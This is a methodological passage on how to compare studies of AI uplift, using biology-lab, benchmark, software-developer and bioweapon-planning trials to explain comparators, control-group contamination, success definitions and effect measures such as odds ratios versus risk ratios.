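| LAB-Bench | Reading papers, figures and databases | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |

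People in the LLM condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Once an hour they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. People in the control condition had the internet but no LLMs.

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 0.413 on average, where 1 is a perfect score. Here is that score against each of the three comparators:

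| Comparator | Its score | 0.413 divided by it | Other differences from novices with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | 0.104 | 4.0 | None by design |
| Experts without LLMs | 0.310 | 1.3 | Training, and 15 to 30 minutes per question instead of up to 90 |
| Models alone, on average | 0.411 | 1.0 | No person, and no chance to combine several models |

Only the first row estimates the effect of AI access, and it is based on answers from just ten people. The study's headline figure of 4.16 uses the same comparator. The second row combines the effect of AI with those of training and time. The third compares the novices with the models they were using, and on this test the novices barely did better.

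The order of the groups also changes between benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 0.277, experts scored 0.222, and novices without LLMs scored 0.051. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored 0.325 and novices with LLMs scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with LLMs scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. A claim such as "novices with AI beat experts" should therefore name the test as well as the comparator.

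### When the control group already has the answer to hand

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks where LLM access made no significant difference. The control group scored 0.582 and the LLM group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper for the task and two hours to study it. Finding that paper may have been the step where an LLM would have helped most. The trial therefore measured how much LLMs help people interpret a paper they already have.

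This explanation is plausible but untested. With only about 15 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A better test would randomly give the paper to half of each group. If LLMs helped only the people without the paper, the explanation would be right.

Two other problems make the benchmark's comparison between people and models unreliable. First, the instructions for participants left out a required part of the last subtask, so the team graded people on seven criteria and models on ten. This doesn't explain the null result, because both groups of people had the same instructions. Second, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as zero, so the models' average partly reflects their safeguards.

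### Human alone, AI alone, and both

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone. An uplift study that adds this test has three arms: people working alone with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The difference between people with the AI and people alone is the uplift. Comparing people with the AI to the AI alone shows whether they improved on the model's work or made it worse. The researchers call it synergy when people with the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

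The uplift ratio here is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people alone. The synergy ratio divides the same score by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the uplift ratio was 4.0 and the synergy ratio was 1.0.

The uplift ratio is undefined if people score zero without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this infinite uplift and take it as a sign that the AI has given people an entirely new capability. I would be careful with that reading in a small trial, because even if each person has a 14% chance of succeeding without AI, a control group of 20 will produce no successes about one time in twenty.

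The synergy comparison can also understate how well the combination does, because it uses the higher of two measured scores, which random error tends to inflate. Suppose people and the AI both have true scores of 50, and we measure each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher measured score will average about 51.7, so a combination that also has a true score of 50 will seem to trail by about 1.7 points on average.

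This bias is probably too small to explain the pattern in the research on human-AI teams. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better (0.07 to 0.39).

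Two of the tasks they discuss show how this can happen. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Across all the experiments, people with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

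Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since used AI agents to find and combine studies of generative AI. Their latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and shows a similar pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results (about 9%) included a test of the AI alone, so the two averages come from largely different sets of experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

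The right comparison depends on what people could do instead. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the comparison that matters is between the doctor's scores with and without AI. If people can hand over the whole task, the AI's own score matters too. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 0.492. The novices could have nearly doubled their score of 0.253 by copying its answers, but they couldn't have known in advance which model would do best.

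### Control groups that no longer do without AI

Control groups of "people without AI" may have different tools in different studies. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that some studies allow the control group only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures what it adds to autocomplete.

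Search engines have made this harder because Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its results. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use the "Web" tab to avoid these summaries. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) banned generative AI tools from their control condition but allowed search engines, even those that use AI behind the scenes. A reviewer who records both conditions as "internet, no AI" will miss this difference.

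Both choices are valid, but they measure different effects. A control group without AI summaries helps to estimate the total effect of LLMs compared with having none, while a control group with ordinary search shows what a chatbot adds to the tools people already have. As those tools include more AI, the amount a chatbot adds may shrink even if chatbots keep improving.

Some people in control groups also use AI covertly. Suppose that people succeed at a rate of p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, and that a share c of the control group secretly gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate is then (1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁, and the difference we observe is:

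p₁ − [(1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁] = (1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

If the true success rates are 30% without AI and 45% with it, the true difference is 15 percentage points. If 20% of the control group uses AI anyway and gets the full benefit, the control group's rate rises to 33% and the observed difference falls to 12 points. If those participants get only half the benefit, the observed difference is 13.5 points.

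Contamination can distort a ratio much more than a difference. Suppose the true success rates are 1% without AI and 10% with it. If 20% of the control group uses AI anyway, that group's rate rises to 2.8%. The difference falls by a fifth, from 9 percentage points to 7.2, but the ratio falls from 10 to about 3.6. Reviewers should therefore be especially wary of ratios from trials where success without AI is rare.

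We can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed difference by 1 − c, but we rarely know c. If c could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the observed difference is 12 points, the true difference would be between 13.3 and 17.1 points. The correction also doesn't recover lost precision. At 20% contamination, a trial needs about 56% more people to have the same chance of detecting the effect as a trial without contamination.

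Excluding control participants who broke the rules by using a chatbot can introduce a new bias. If they were the ones who were struggling, excluding them leaves an unusually able control group and makes the AI look less useful. It is safer to report the result both with and without them.

Preventing contamination is better than correcting for it. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and keeping the two groups apart. They also suggest an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Zhang and colleagues logged all LLM use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Most people on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to try hard, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it also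 gave them little reason to cheat.

### When people refuse to work without AI

The trial by Becker and colleagues at METR had little contamination. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers earned $150 an hour. The developers listed the tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

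Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The team found 3 cases of developers using AI when it was not allowed in 54 screen recordings. In the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers didn't use it 16.4% of the time. If those rates held across all tasks, AI use differed between the two conditions by about 78 percentage points rather than 100, and the slowdown from using AI would be closer to 24% than the measured 19%. This kind of dilution shrinks a measured effect but can't reverse it, so cheating does not explain why a tool people expected to help appeared to slow them down.

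METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup within a year may not be due to better AI alone. The follow-up paid only $50 an hour, and not all of the original developers returned. More importantly, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

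For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI reduces the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 is 20%. If the developer keeps out all 40, it is 10%. Random assignment gives a fair estimate for the tasks that enter the trial, but the trial provides no data on the tasks left out.

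Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Because this happened after random assignment, it made the two sets of completed tasks less alike. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers, and that the data are only very weak evidence of the size of the change since early 2025.

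METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would also make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part.

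Surveys are a poor substitute for a control group. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR was running a trial in March 2025 that found a slowdown. Both findings could be true, because the value of work is different from speed and the survey and trial involved different people. But the developers in the trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR doubts that the gains are as large as the survey respondents reported.

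### Expert baselines

We need to know who the experts in any baseline were, how long they had, what they earned and which tools they could use. We need the same details for the human task times used to calculate time horizons, which later sections cover.

Zhang et al. gave their experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. On the three tests where I have compared experts with novices, the novices had up to 90 minutes. The extra time may have helped, since novices with LLMs generally improved as they worked. Novices recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, so comparing their first recorded answers with the experts' final ones would remove most of the difference in time.

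The experts' pay is unclear. The paper lists $50 an hour for the programmers and $28 for "non-coding experts", but that term seems to mean the ten novices who answered the written questions. If the experts were paid little and had no reward for correct answers, they could have scored well below what they can do when a result matters to them.

The ban on LLMs and colleagues also makes these experts unlike most professionals, who can ask a colleague and increasingly use AI. The comparison suggests that novices with LLMs can match the test scores of trained people who work alone and quickly. It does not show that AI closes the gap between novices and experts, because experts with LLMs might have improved just as much. To find out, a study would need to test both groups with and without AI.

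### Moving two studies to one comparator

Suppose three refrigerator trials use the same fault and have 200 similar novices per arm. In the first, 45% succeed with AI and 30% with web search, a difference of 15 points. In the second, 45% succeed with AI and 40% with a telephone line to a technician, a difference of 5 points. The second difference is smaller because the comparison group did better. The third trial compares the telephone line with web search and finds success rates of 40% and 30%. Adding its 10-point difference to the second trial's 5 points gives an estimated gain of 15 points for AI over web search, the same as in the first trial.

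The indirect estimate is less certain because it includes the chance error of two trials. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, compared with 6 to 24 for the first trial. The estimate also depends on the telephone line being equally useful in both trials.

The following rules apply to most conversions:

1. Use the comparator named in the target quantity.
2. Check what people in each comparison group could actually use, and for how long. Two groups labelled "internet only" may not match.
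3. If both studies measured the chosen comparator, recalculate both effects against it.
4. If one study did not, look for a third that links the two comparators. Add or subtract the differences found within each trial, and do not borrow a control group's score from another trial, because its participants may have been more or less able.
5. If people in the control group may have used AI, show the result for a range of plausible contamination rates.
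6. Keep comparisons with experts or with models alone separate from comparisons between randomised groups.

Sometimes no conversion is possible. If a study reports only that novices with AI scored 1.3 times as much as experts, we cannot work out how much the AI helped them, because nobody measured similar novices without it. The same problem arises when both groups received an aid, such as the paper in Long-Form Virology, unless another study shows how much the aid helped. We also cannot correct for people who refused to take part, or for tasks that people held back, without some evidence of how much AI would have helped those people or with those tasks. In these cases the reviewer should report the two results separately, each with its own comparator.

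The two biology trials from February 2026 do not need this kind of conversion, since both compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. Their control groups may still have differed in the details, but the trials differ more obviously in what the novices had to do to succeed.

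## Check what counted as success

Studies with the same control condition can still disagree because they count different things as success. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues counted completed projects, completed tasks, days and intermediate steps for the same 153 people. Slightly fewer novices completed the whole project with LLMs than without, but the LLM group did better on most of the other measures.

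### How the laboratory trial worked

The team recruited adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques they would need. About four in five were undergraduates. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The LLM group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Network filters blocked LLMs, including AI search summaries, for the internet-only group. Only four of its members later admitted to using AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

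After a warm-up exercise, participants worked on four tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The first three made up the "core sequence". Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as many times as they liked. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before delivering them, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used an LLM.

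The team registered the trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan later, before the analysts knew who was in which group. The main results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Comparison | When chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), P = 0.759 | Registered main outcome |
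| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | Ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62), P = 0.059 | Planned secondary outcome |
| Cell culture, people who attended throughout | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | Ratio 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63), P = 0.025 | Planned supporting analysis |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | Ratio 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69), P = 0.752 | Planned secondary outcome |
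| Virus production | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | Ratio 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29), P = 0.192 | Planned secondary outcome |
| RNA measurement | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43), P = 0.290 | Planned secondary outcome |
| Average days to succeed at cell culture | 33.3 | 39.3 | 6.0 fewer days (1.0 to 11.1), P = 0.02 | Planned exploratory outcome |
| Steps at which more of the group succeeded | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | No single ratio | Exploratory |
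| Success on a "typical" task | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | After the results were known |

### What each outcome means

The main outcome comes closest to measuring whether LLMs help a novice complete a whole project. But "completing the workflow" meant passing three separate tasks, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. The team also supplied the materials and simplified some of the work.

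The cell-culture result concerns a single skill. The difference between the LLM and control groups was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but not among all 153. The two results are very close. Leaving out the other 25 people removes two successes from each group, 11 failures from the LLM group and 10 from the control group, which widens the gap in success rates from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

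Attendance also comes after random assignment, so access to an LLM could affect who keeps coming. Almost equal numbers fell short in the two groups (13 and 12), but the result for all participants should still come first. The P-values also call for caution. The tests of success rates were one-sided, meaning they could only detect a benefit from LLMs, and two-sided tests would roughly double the P-values. The team also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

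The six-day figure is the difference in average time to success over a period of about 53 days, with people who had not succeeded by the end counted as having taken the whole period. It therefore depends on how many people succeeded, and is not the time an LLM saves a successful person. If everyone who succeeded, in either group, had done so on day 30, the trial's success rates would still make the LLM group's average about three days lower, only because more of its members succeeded. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat time as a rough sign of overall efficiency.

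The team handled dropouts differently in the two kinds of analysis. It counted them as failures when calculating success rates. When analyzing time, it included them only until they left, which in effect assumes that they would have done as well as those who stayed. Both methods are defensible, but a reviewer who compares one study's success rates with another's times should know that the studies may have counted dropouts differently.

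The ratio of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combines all five exercises, including the warm-up, and allows for differences in people's skill. It is a prediction for a new, similar task, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that LLMs would help. Its interval happens to have the same upper end, 2.62, as the interval for the main outcome, but the two refer to different things. The gain for a whole project can exceed the limit for one task because gains can multiply across tasks. If LLMs made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely.

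For the trial's core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, reports the 5% and 7% completion rates and then a "best estimate" of between 0.69 and 2.4. Readers could easily mistake this range for the uncertainty in the registered comparison, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The narrower range may well be the better estimate, but the summary should say that it comes from a model the team fitted after seeing the results.

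### Why rare success hides an effect

The main outcome rests on nine successes, four in the LLM group and five in the control group. Two more successes in the LLM group would have made the ratio 1.18, and two fewer would have made it 0.39. To reach significance on the team's own test, the LLM group would have needed 13 successes, or about 2.6 times the control rate, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

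The team had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

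Requiring several successes from the same person makes this problem worse. In the control group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, 18% at cloning and 12% at virus production. If these successes were independent, only about 1% would have completed all three tasks. The actual figure was 6.6%, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and probably also because a few able people did well at everything. The main outcome therefore depends heavily on how many such people happened to be assigned to each group.

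The result is still good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but it is poor evidence about anything smaller.

### The case for partial progress, and against it

A yes-or-no outcome gives the same score to someone who never started a task and someone who failed at the last step. When hardly anyone finishes, it captures little of what happened during the trial. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM group was ahead at every step except the final one in molecular cloning. Separate models for each task gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that LLMs helped people get further.

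People who reach a late step may finish if they have more time, so partial progress can be an early sign of an effect that an eight-week trial would miss. It can also show where the help stops. In molecular cloning, LLM users requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but did not request the correct materials any sooner. The models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences or materials. The success rates of 15.6% and 18.4% do not show where the help stopped.

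The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached step five of a task had also passed steps one to four, and the same people attempted all four tasks. A few more capable or determined people in one group could therefore put it ahead at nearly every step. The chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 21 times in 22 tosses is about 1 in 180,000, but that figure assumes independent tosses and doesn't apply here. Active Site gives the count as 16 out of 17 for the same trial, which shows that the total depends on how someone divides the work into steps.

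A person could also complete at least seven of the 22 steps just by starting a task or asking for materials, even the wrong ones. An LLM that makes people more confident could therefore increase the number of steps they complete without making them more capable.

The team had registered a milestone for each task as a partial outcome. In the virus-production task, the milestone and the final test measured different properties of the sample, so the milestone was not really a stage on the way to success. In the LLM group, only 10 people reached the milestone, but 14 passed the final test. The two groups reached the milestone at almost the same rate (13.0% with LLMs and 13.2% without). For the 22-step analysis, the team used a lower threshold at that stage, and the LLM group was ahead there.

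Partial progress is most useful for finding out where AI helps and whether a longer trial would be worthwhile. It can't replace completion as the measure of whether people can finish a project. If the last step is the hardest, AI may help people reach it faster without helping any more of them finish.

### When a second attempt counts

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows how much the number of attempts can matter. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task that ended with bacteria making a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet only. Anyone who failed could try once more.

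| What counts as success | With o1 | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completing all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Completing within two attempts, with the protein confirmed by a laboratory test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The success rate with AI was three times the control group's in the first row and a third higher in the second, so a report could quote either figure. Neither figure is reliable with only five people per group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap this large in its favour about a quarter of the time, and one more success in the control group would have halved the ratio from 3.0 to 1.5.

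Retries tend to shrink the ratio of success rates with and without AI, even in a large trial. Suppose each attempt succeeds 60% of the time with AI and 20% of the time without it, and that people learn nothing from failing. The ratio is 3.0 after one attempt. After two, the success rates are 84% and 36%, and the ratio is 2.3. After five, they are 99% and 67%, and it is 1.5. The AI is equally useful on every attempt, but the people without it have more chances to catch up. A study that allowed one attempt is therefore not comparable with the eight-week trial, where attempts were unlimited, unless both report first-attempt results.

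In the pilot, an expert offered help to people who were stuck and gave brief guidance to those who needed a second attempt. Four people in the control group needed one, compared with two in the AI group, so the control group probably received more of this guidance. The expert may have provided some of the benefit that the AI would otherwise have added. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the control group's success at face value.

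They recommend that future studies use a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since an easy task leaves AI little room to help. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows the risk in this. A hard task reveals uplift only if AI helps a fair number of people finish it, because otherwise both groups fail. Their other suggestion, to divide the task into segments, is more useful. People would attempt each segment even if they had failed the one before, so everyone would provide evidence about every part of the task. In the eight-week trial, by contrast, anyone who could not grow cells never attempted virus production.

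Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description and give up on formal statistical tests. Watching volunteers closely in an earlier version of the pilot did show them that the AI kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Observations like this help explain how AI helps or hinders people, but deciding how much it helps still requires a count from a reasonably large trial.

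### Time saved when nobody knows the right answer

Some studies measure time because they cannot check whether the work is correct. CORE-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and obtain its results. When the best agents came close to a perfect score, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) added a small uplift study. Five of the study's authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Two or three of them worked on each paper, randomly assigned to work alone or with a coding agent running GPT-5.4. There were 25 sessions of each kind, each limited to three hours.

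Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after allowing for differences between papers and between people. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio may be higher, because five sessions without the agent and none with it reached the three-hour limit. The analysis counts those five as taking exactly three hours, although finishing the work would have taken longer.

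We can't tell whether the faster sessions produced equally good results. For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one person obtained the published number, but Nadgir and colleagues list these matches by paper, not by whether the person had used the agent. Even a match wouldn't show that a result was correct, because the published number may be wrong. Someone who accepts the first plausible answer will finish sooner than someone who checks it, so a time saving is hard to interpret without a success rate.

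The participants also knew which condition they were in, and as co-authors of the paper they may have wanted a particular result. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work apart from some initial setup, so the study mostly compares a person working alone with an agent working alone. Nadgir and colleagues point out that people who reproduce a result by hand also come to understand the code and data, and that a measure of time leaves out this understanding.

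### Checks before comparing outcomes

The following checks catch most of these problems:

1. Put the registered main outcome first, even if another result is more striking. Compare the report with the registration and record any changes. After their participants had finished, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, because the supplies they had provided made the original unrealistic. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either one. The new success rate is still not comparable with that of a study that used the old threshold.
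2. List every outcome the study measured, including those that showed no difference, and note when the researchers chose each one.
3. Compare results only for the same number of attempts, the same time limit and the same amount of outside help. If the limits differ, look for results at a point that both studies reached, such as the end of the first attempt.
4. Treat dropouts the same way in every study. The simplest rule is to count everyone assigned to a group and to treat those who left as failures.
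5. For any measure of time, find out how the researchers treated unfinished work, and report the success rate beside it.

The same checks apply to repeats of a single trial. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the laboratory trial as models and users change. A repeat with 2026 models would need the same tasks, thresholds and time limits for its results to be comparable. If it kept the same main outcome, it would also need more people. With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, even a one-sided test would require about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as in 2025. The repeat could be smaller if it registered a second main outcome that more people can achieve, such as success at cell culture, and kept the full sequence for comparison with the first trial.

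## Put the effects on a common scale

Two studies can use the same control condition and definition of success and still be hard to compare because one reports a difference and the other a ratio. Most uplift studies use one of four measures, three of which compare success rates and one of which compares average scores.

### Four measures and what they leave out

Let p₁ be the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 40% success rate means odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. For scores, let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores with and without AI, and s the standard deviation of individual scores. The examples below use the first refrigerator trial (40% against 30%) and the planning scores from the extraction example (62 against 54, with a standard deviation of 16).

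| Measure | Formula | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 10 percentage points | How common success was without AI |
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 1.33 | How many more people succeed |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 1.56 | Both of the above |
| Standardised mean difference | (m₁ − m₀) ÷ s | 0.5 | The size of the gain in marks, and how varied the participants were |

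The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad. Here it just means the chance of success.

A risk difference of 10 points could be a rise from 1% to 11%, which makes success eleven times as common, or from 45% to 55%, which makes it about 1.2 times as common. A risk ratio of 3 could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is two extra successes per thousand people, or from 20% to 60%, which is 400 extra per thousand.

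The risk ratio also depends on whether we count successes or failures. If AI raises the success rate from 98% to 99%, the risk ratio is 1.01 for successes but 0.5 for failures. The odds ratio is 2.02 for successes and 1 ÷ 2.02 for failures, so both versions carry the same information. This symmetry is one reason statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes usually produce odds ratios.

Few people think in odds, and many readers mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, which is the ratio of success rates. The mistake is harmless when success is rare in both groups. For the core sequence in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, the odds ratio is 0.78 and the risk ratio is 0.79. When success is more common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, sometimes much further.

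### "4.16× more accurate"

It is easy to make this mistake with Zhang and colleagues' headline result. In the abstract, they describe novices with LLMs as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but in the results section they label that interval as one for an odds ratio. They also report that LLM access raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, because the reported figures fit that reading better than a ratio of success rates. If it were a ratio of success rates, 5% would have risen to about 21%. As an odds ratio, it would raise 5% to 18%, or to 17.3% if the control rate was 4.8% before rounding. Novices with LLMs were about 3.5 times as accurate as those without (the risk ratio), a gain of about 12 percentage points (the risk difference). At a control rate of exactly 5%, the odds ratio's interval converts to 2.4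 to 5.3 for the risk ratio and 7 to 22 points for the risk difference.

That is still a large effect. The wording does little damage here because correct answers were rare without LLMs, but the same odds ratio would mean something very different on easier questions:

| Success without AI | Success with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 |
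| 5% | 18% | 13 points | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 31 points | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 1.2 |

Someone who applied "4.16 times" to a test on which half the control group succeeded would predict a success rate of 208%.

The adjusted accuracies are also lower than the raw scores. Zhang and colleagues state the LLM group's average score in the text for six benchmarks, and these averages range from 25.3% to 53.4%, well above the adjusted 17%. The likely reason is that the 5% and 17% are a statistical model's estimates for a typical person on a typical question, and the typical question was hard. This is a guess, because the paper explains the models used to analyse participants' written notes but not the one that produced the 4.16.

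Adjustment can change an odds ratio even when it corrects no bias. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard and half are moderate, and AI access has an odds ratio of 4.16 on both. Success rises from 5% to 18% on the hard questions and from 50% to 81% on the moderate ones. Over the whole test it rises from 27.5% to 49.3%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.6. Both odds ratios are correct, but 4.16 is for questions of the same difficulty and 2.6 is for the test as a whole. Two teams with identical data could publish different odds ratios because only one adjusted for difficulty. The risk difference doesn't have this problem, because the overall gain of 22 percentage points is the average of the gains of 13 and 31. A reviewer who records an odds ratio should also record what the researchers adjusted it for.

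The choice of measure affects which test seems to show the largest effect. Zhang and colleagues call the fourfold gain on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a rise of 31 points, "the most extreme case". On the Virology Capabilities Test, the gain was only 23 points, but novices with LLMs scored 5.4 times as high as those without. On a programming task about DNA fragments, the score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. That is the largest gain of the three in points, at 61, but only the second-largest ratio, at 4.7.

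### When a ratio cannot reach the threshold

If nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio of the treatment group's score to the control group's score, p₀, cannot exceed 1 ÷ p₀. The limit is 20 when the control group scores 5%, 4 when it scores 25%, and 1.25 when it scores 80%. This matters when a developer sets a safety threshold as a ratio, as Anthropic did in 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the two-day bioweapon-planning trial mentioned earlier. Anthropic recruited the participants, 8 to 10 per group, through two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude without safeguards, including its extended thinking and research tools. Participants could use any other software but received no hints about which tools to use. The consultancy Deloitte graded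 the plans with a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these results as uplift of 1.70× and 2.53×, the ratios of each model group's average score to the control group's before rounding. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested in an earlier round, had an uplift of 1.53× under an updated version of the rubric. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one, so 1.70× may be too low.

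Anthropic had concluded that uplift of 5× or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

Epoch AI pointed out that with a control score of 25%, reaching the upper threshold of 5× would take a score of 125%. Scores may have been able to exceed 100%, but the card does not give their range. If 100% was the maximum, even a perfect set of plans would have reached only 4×, and no model could have met the threshold in this trial.

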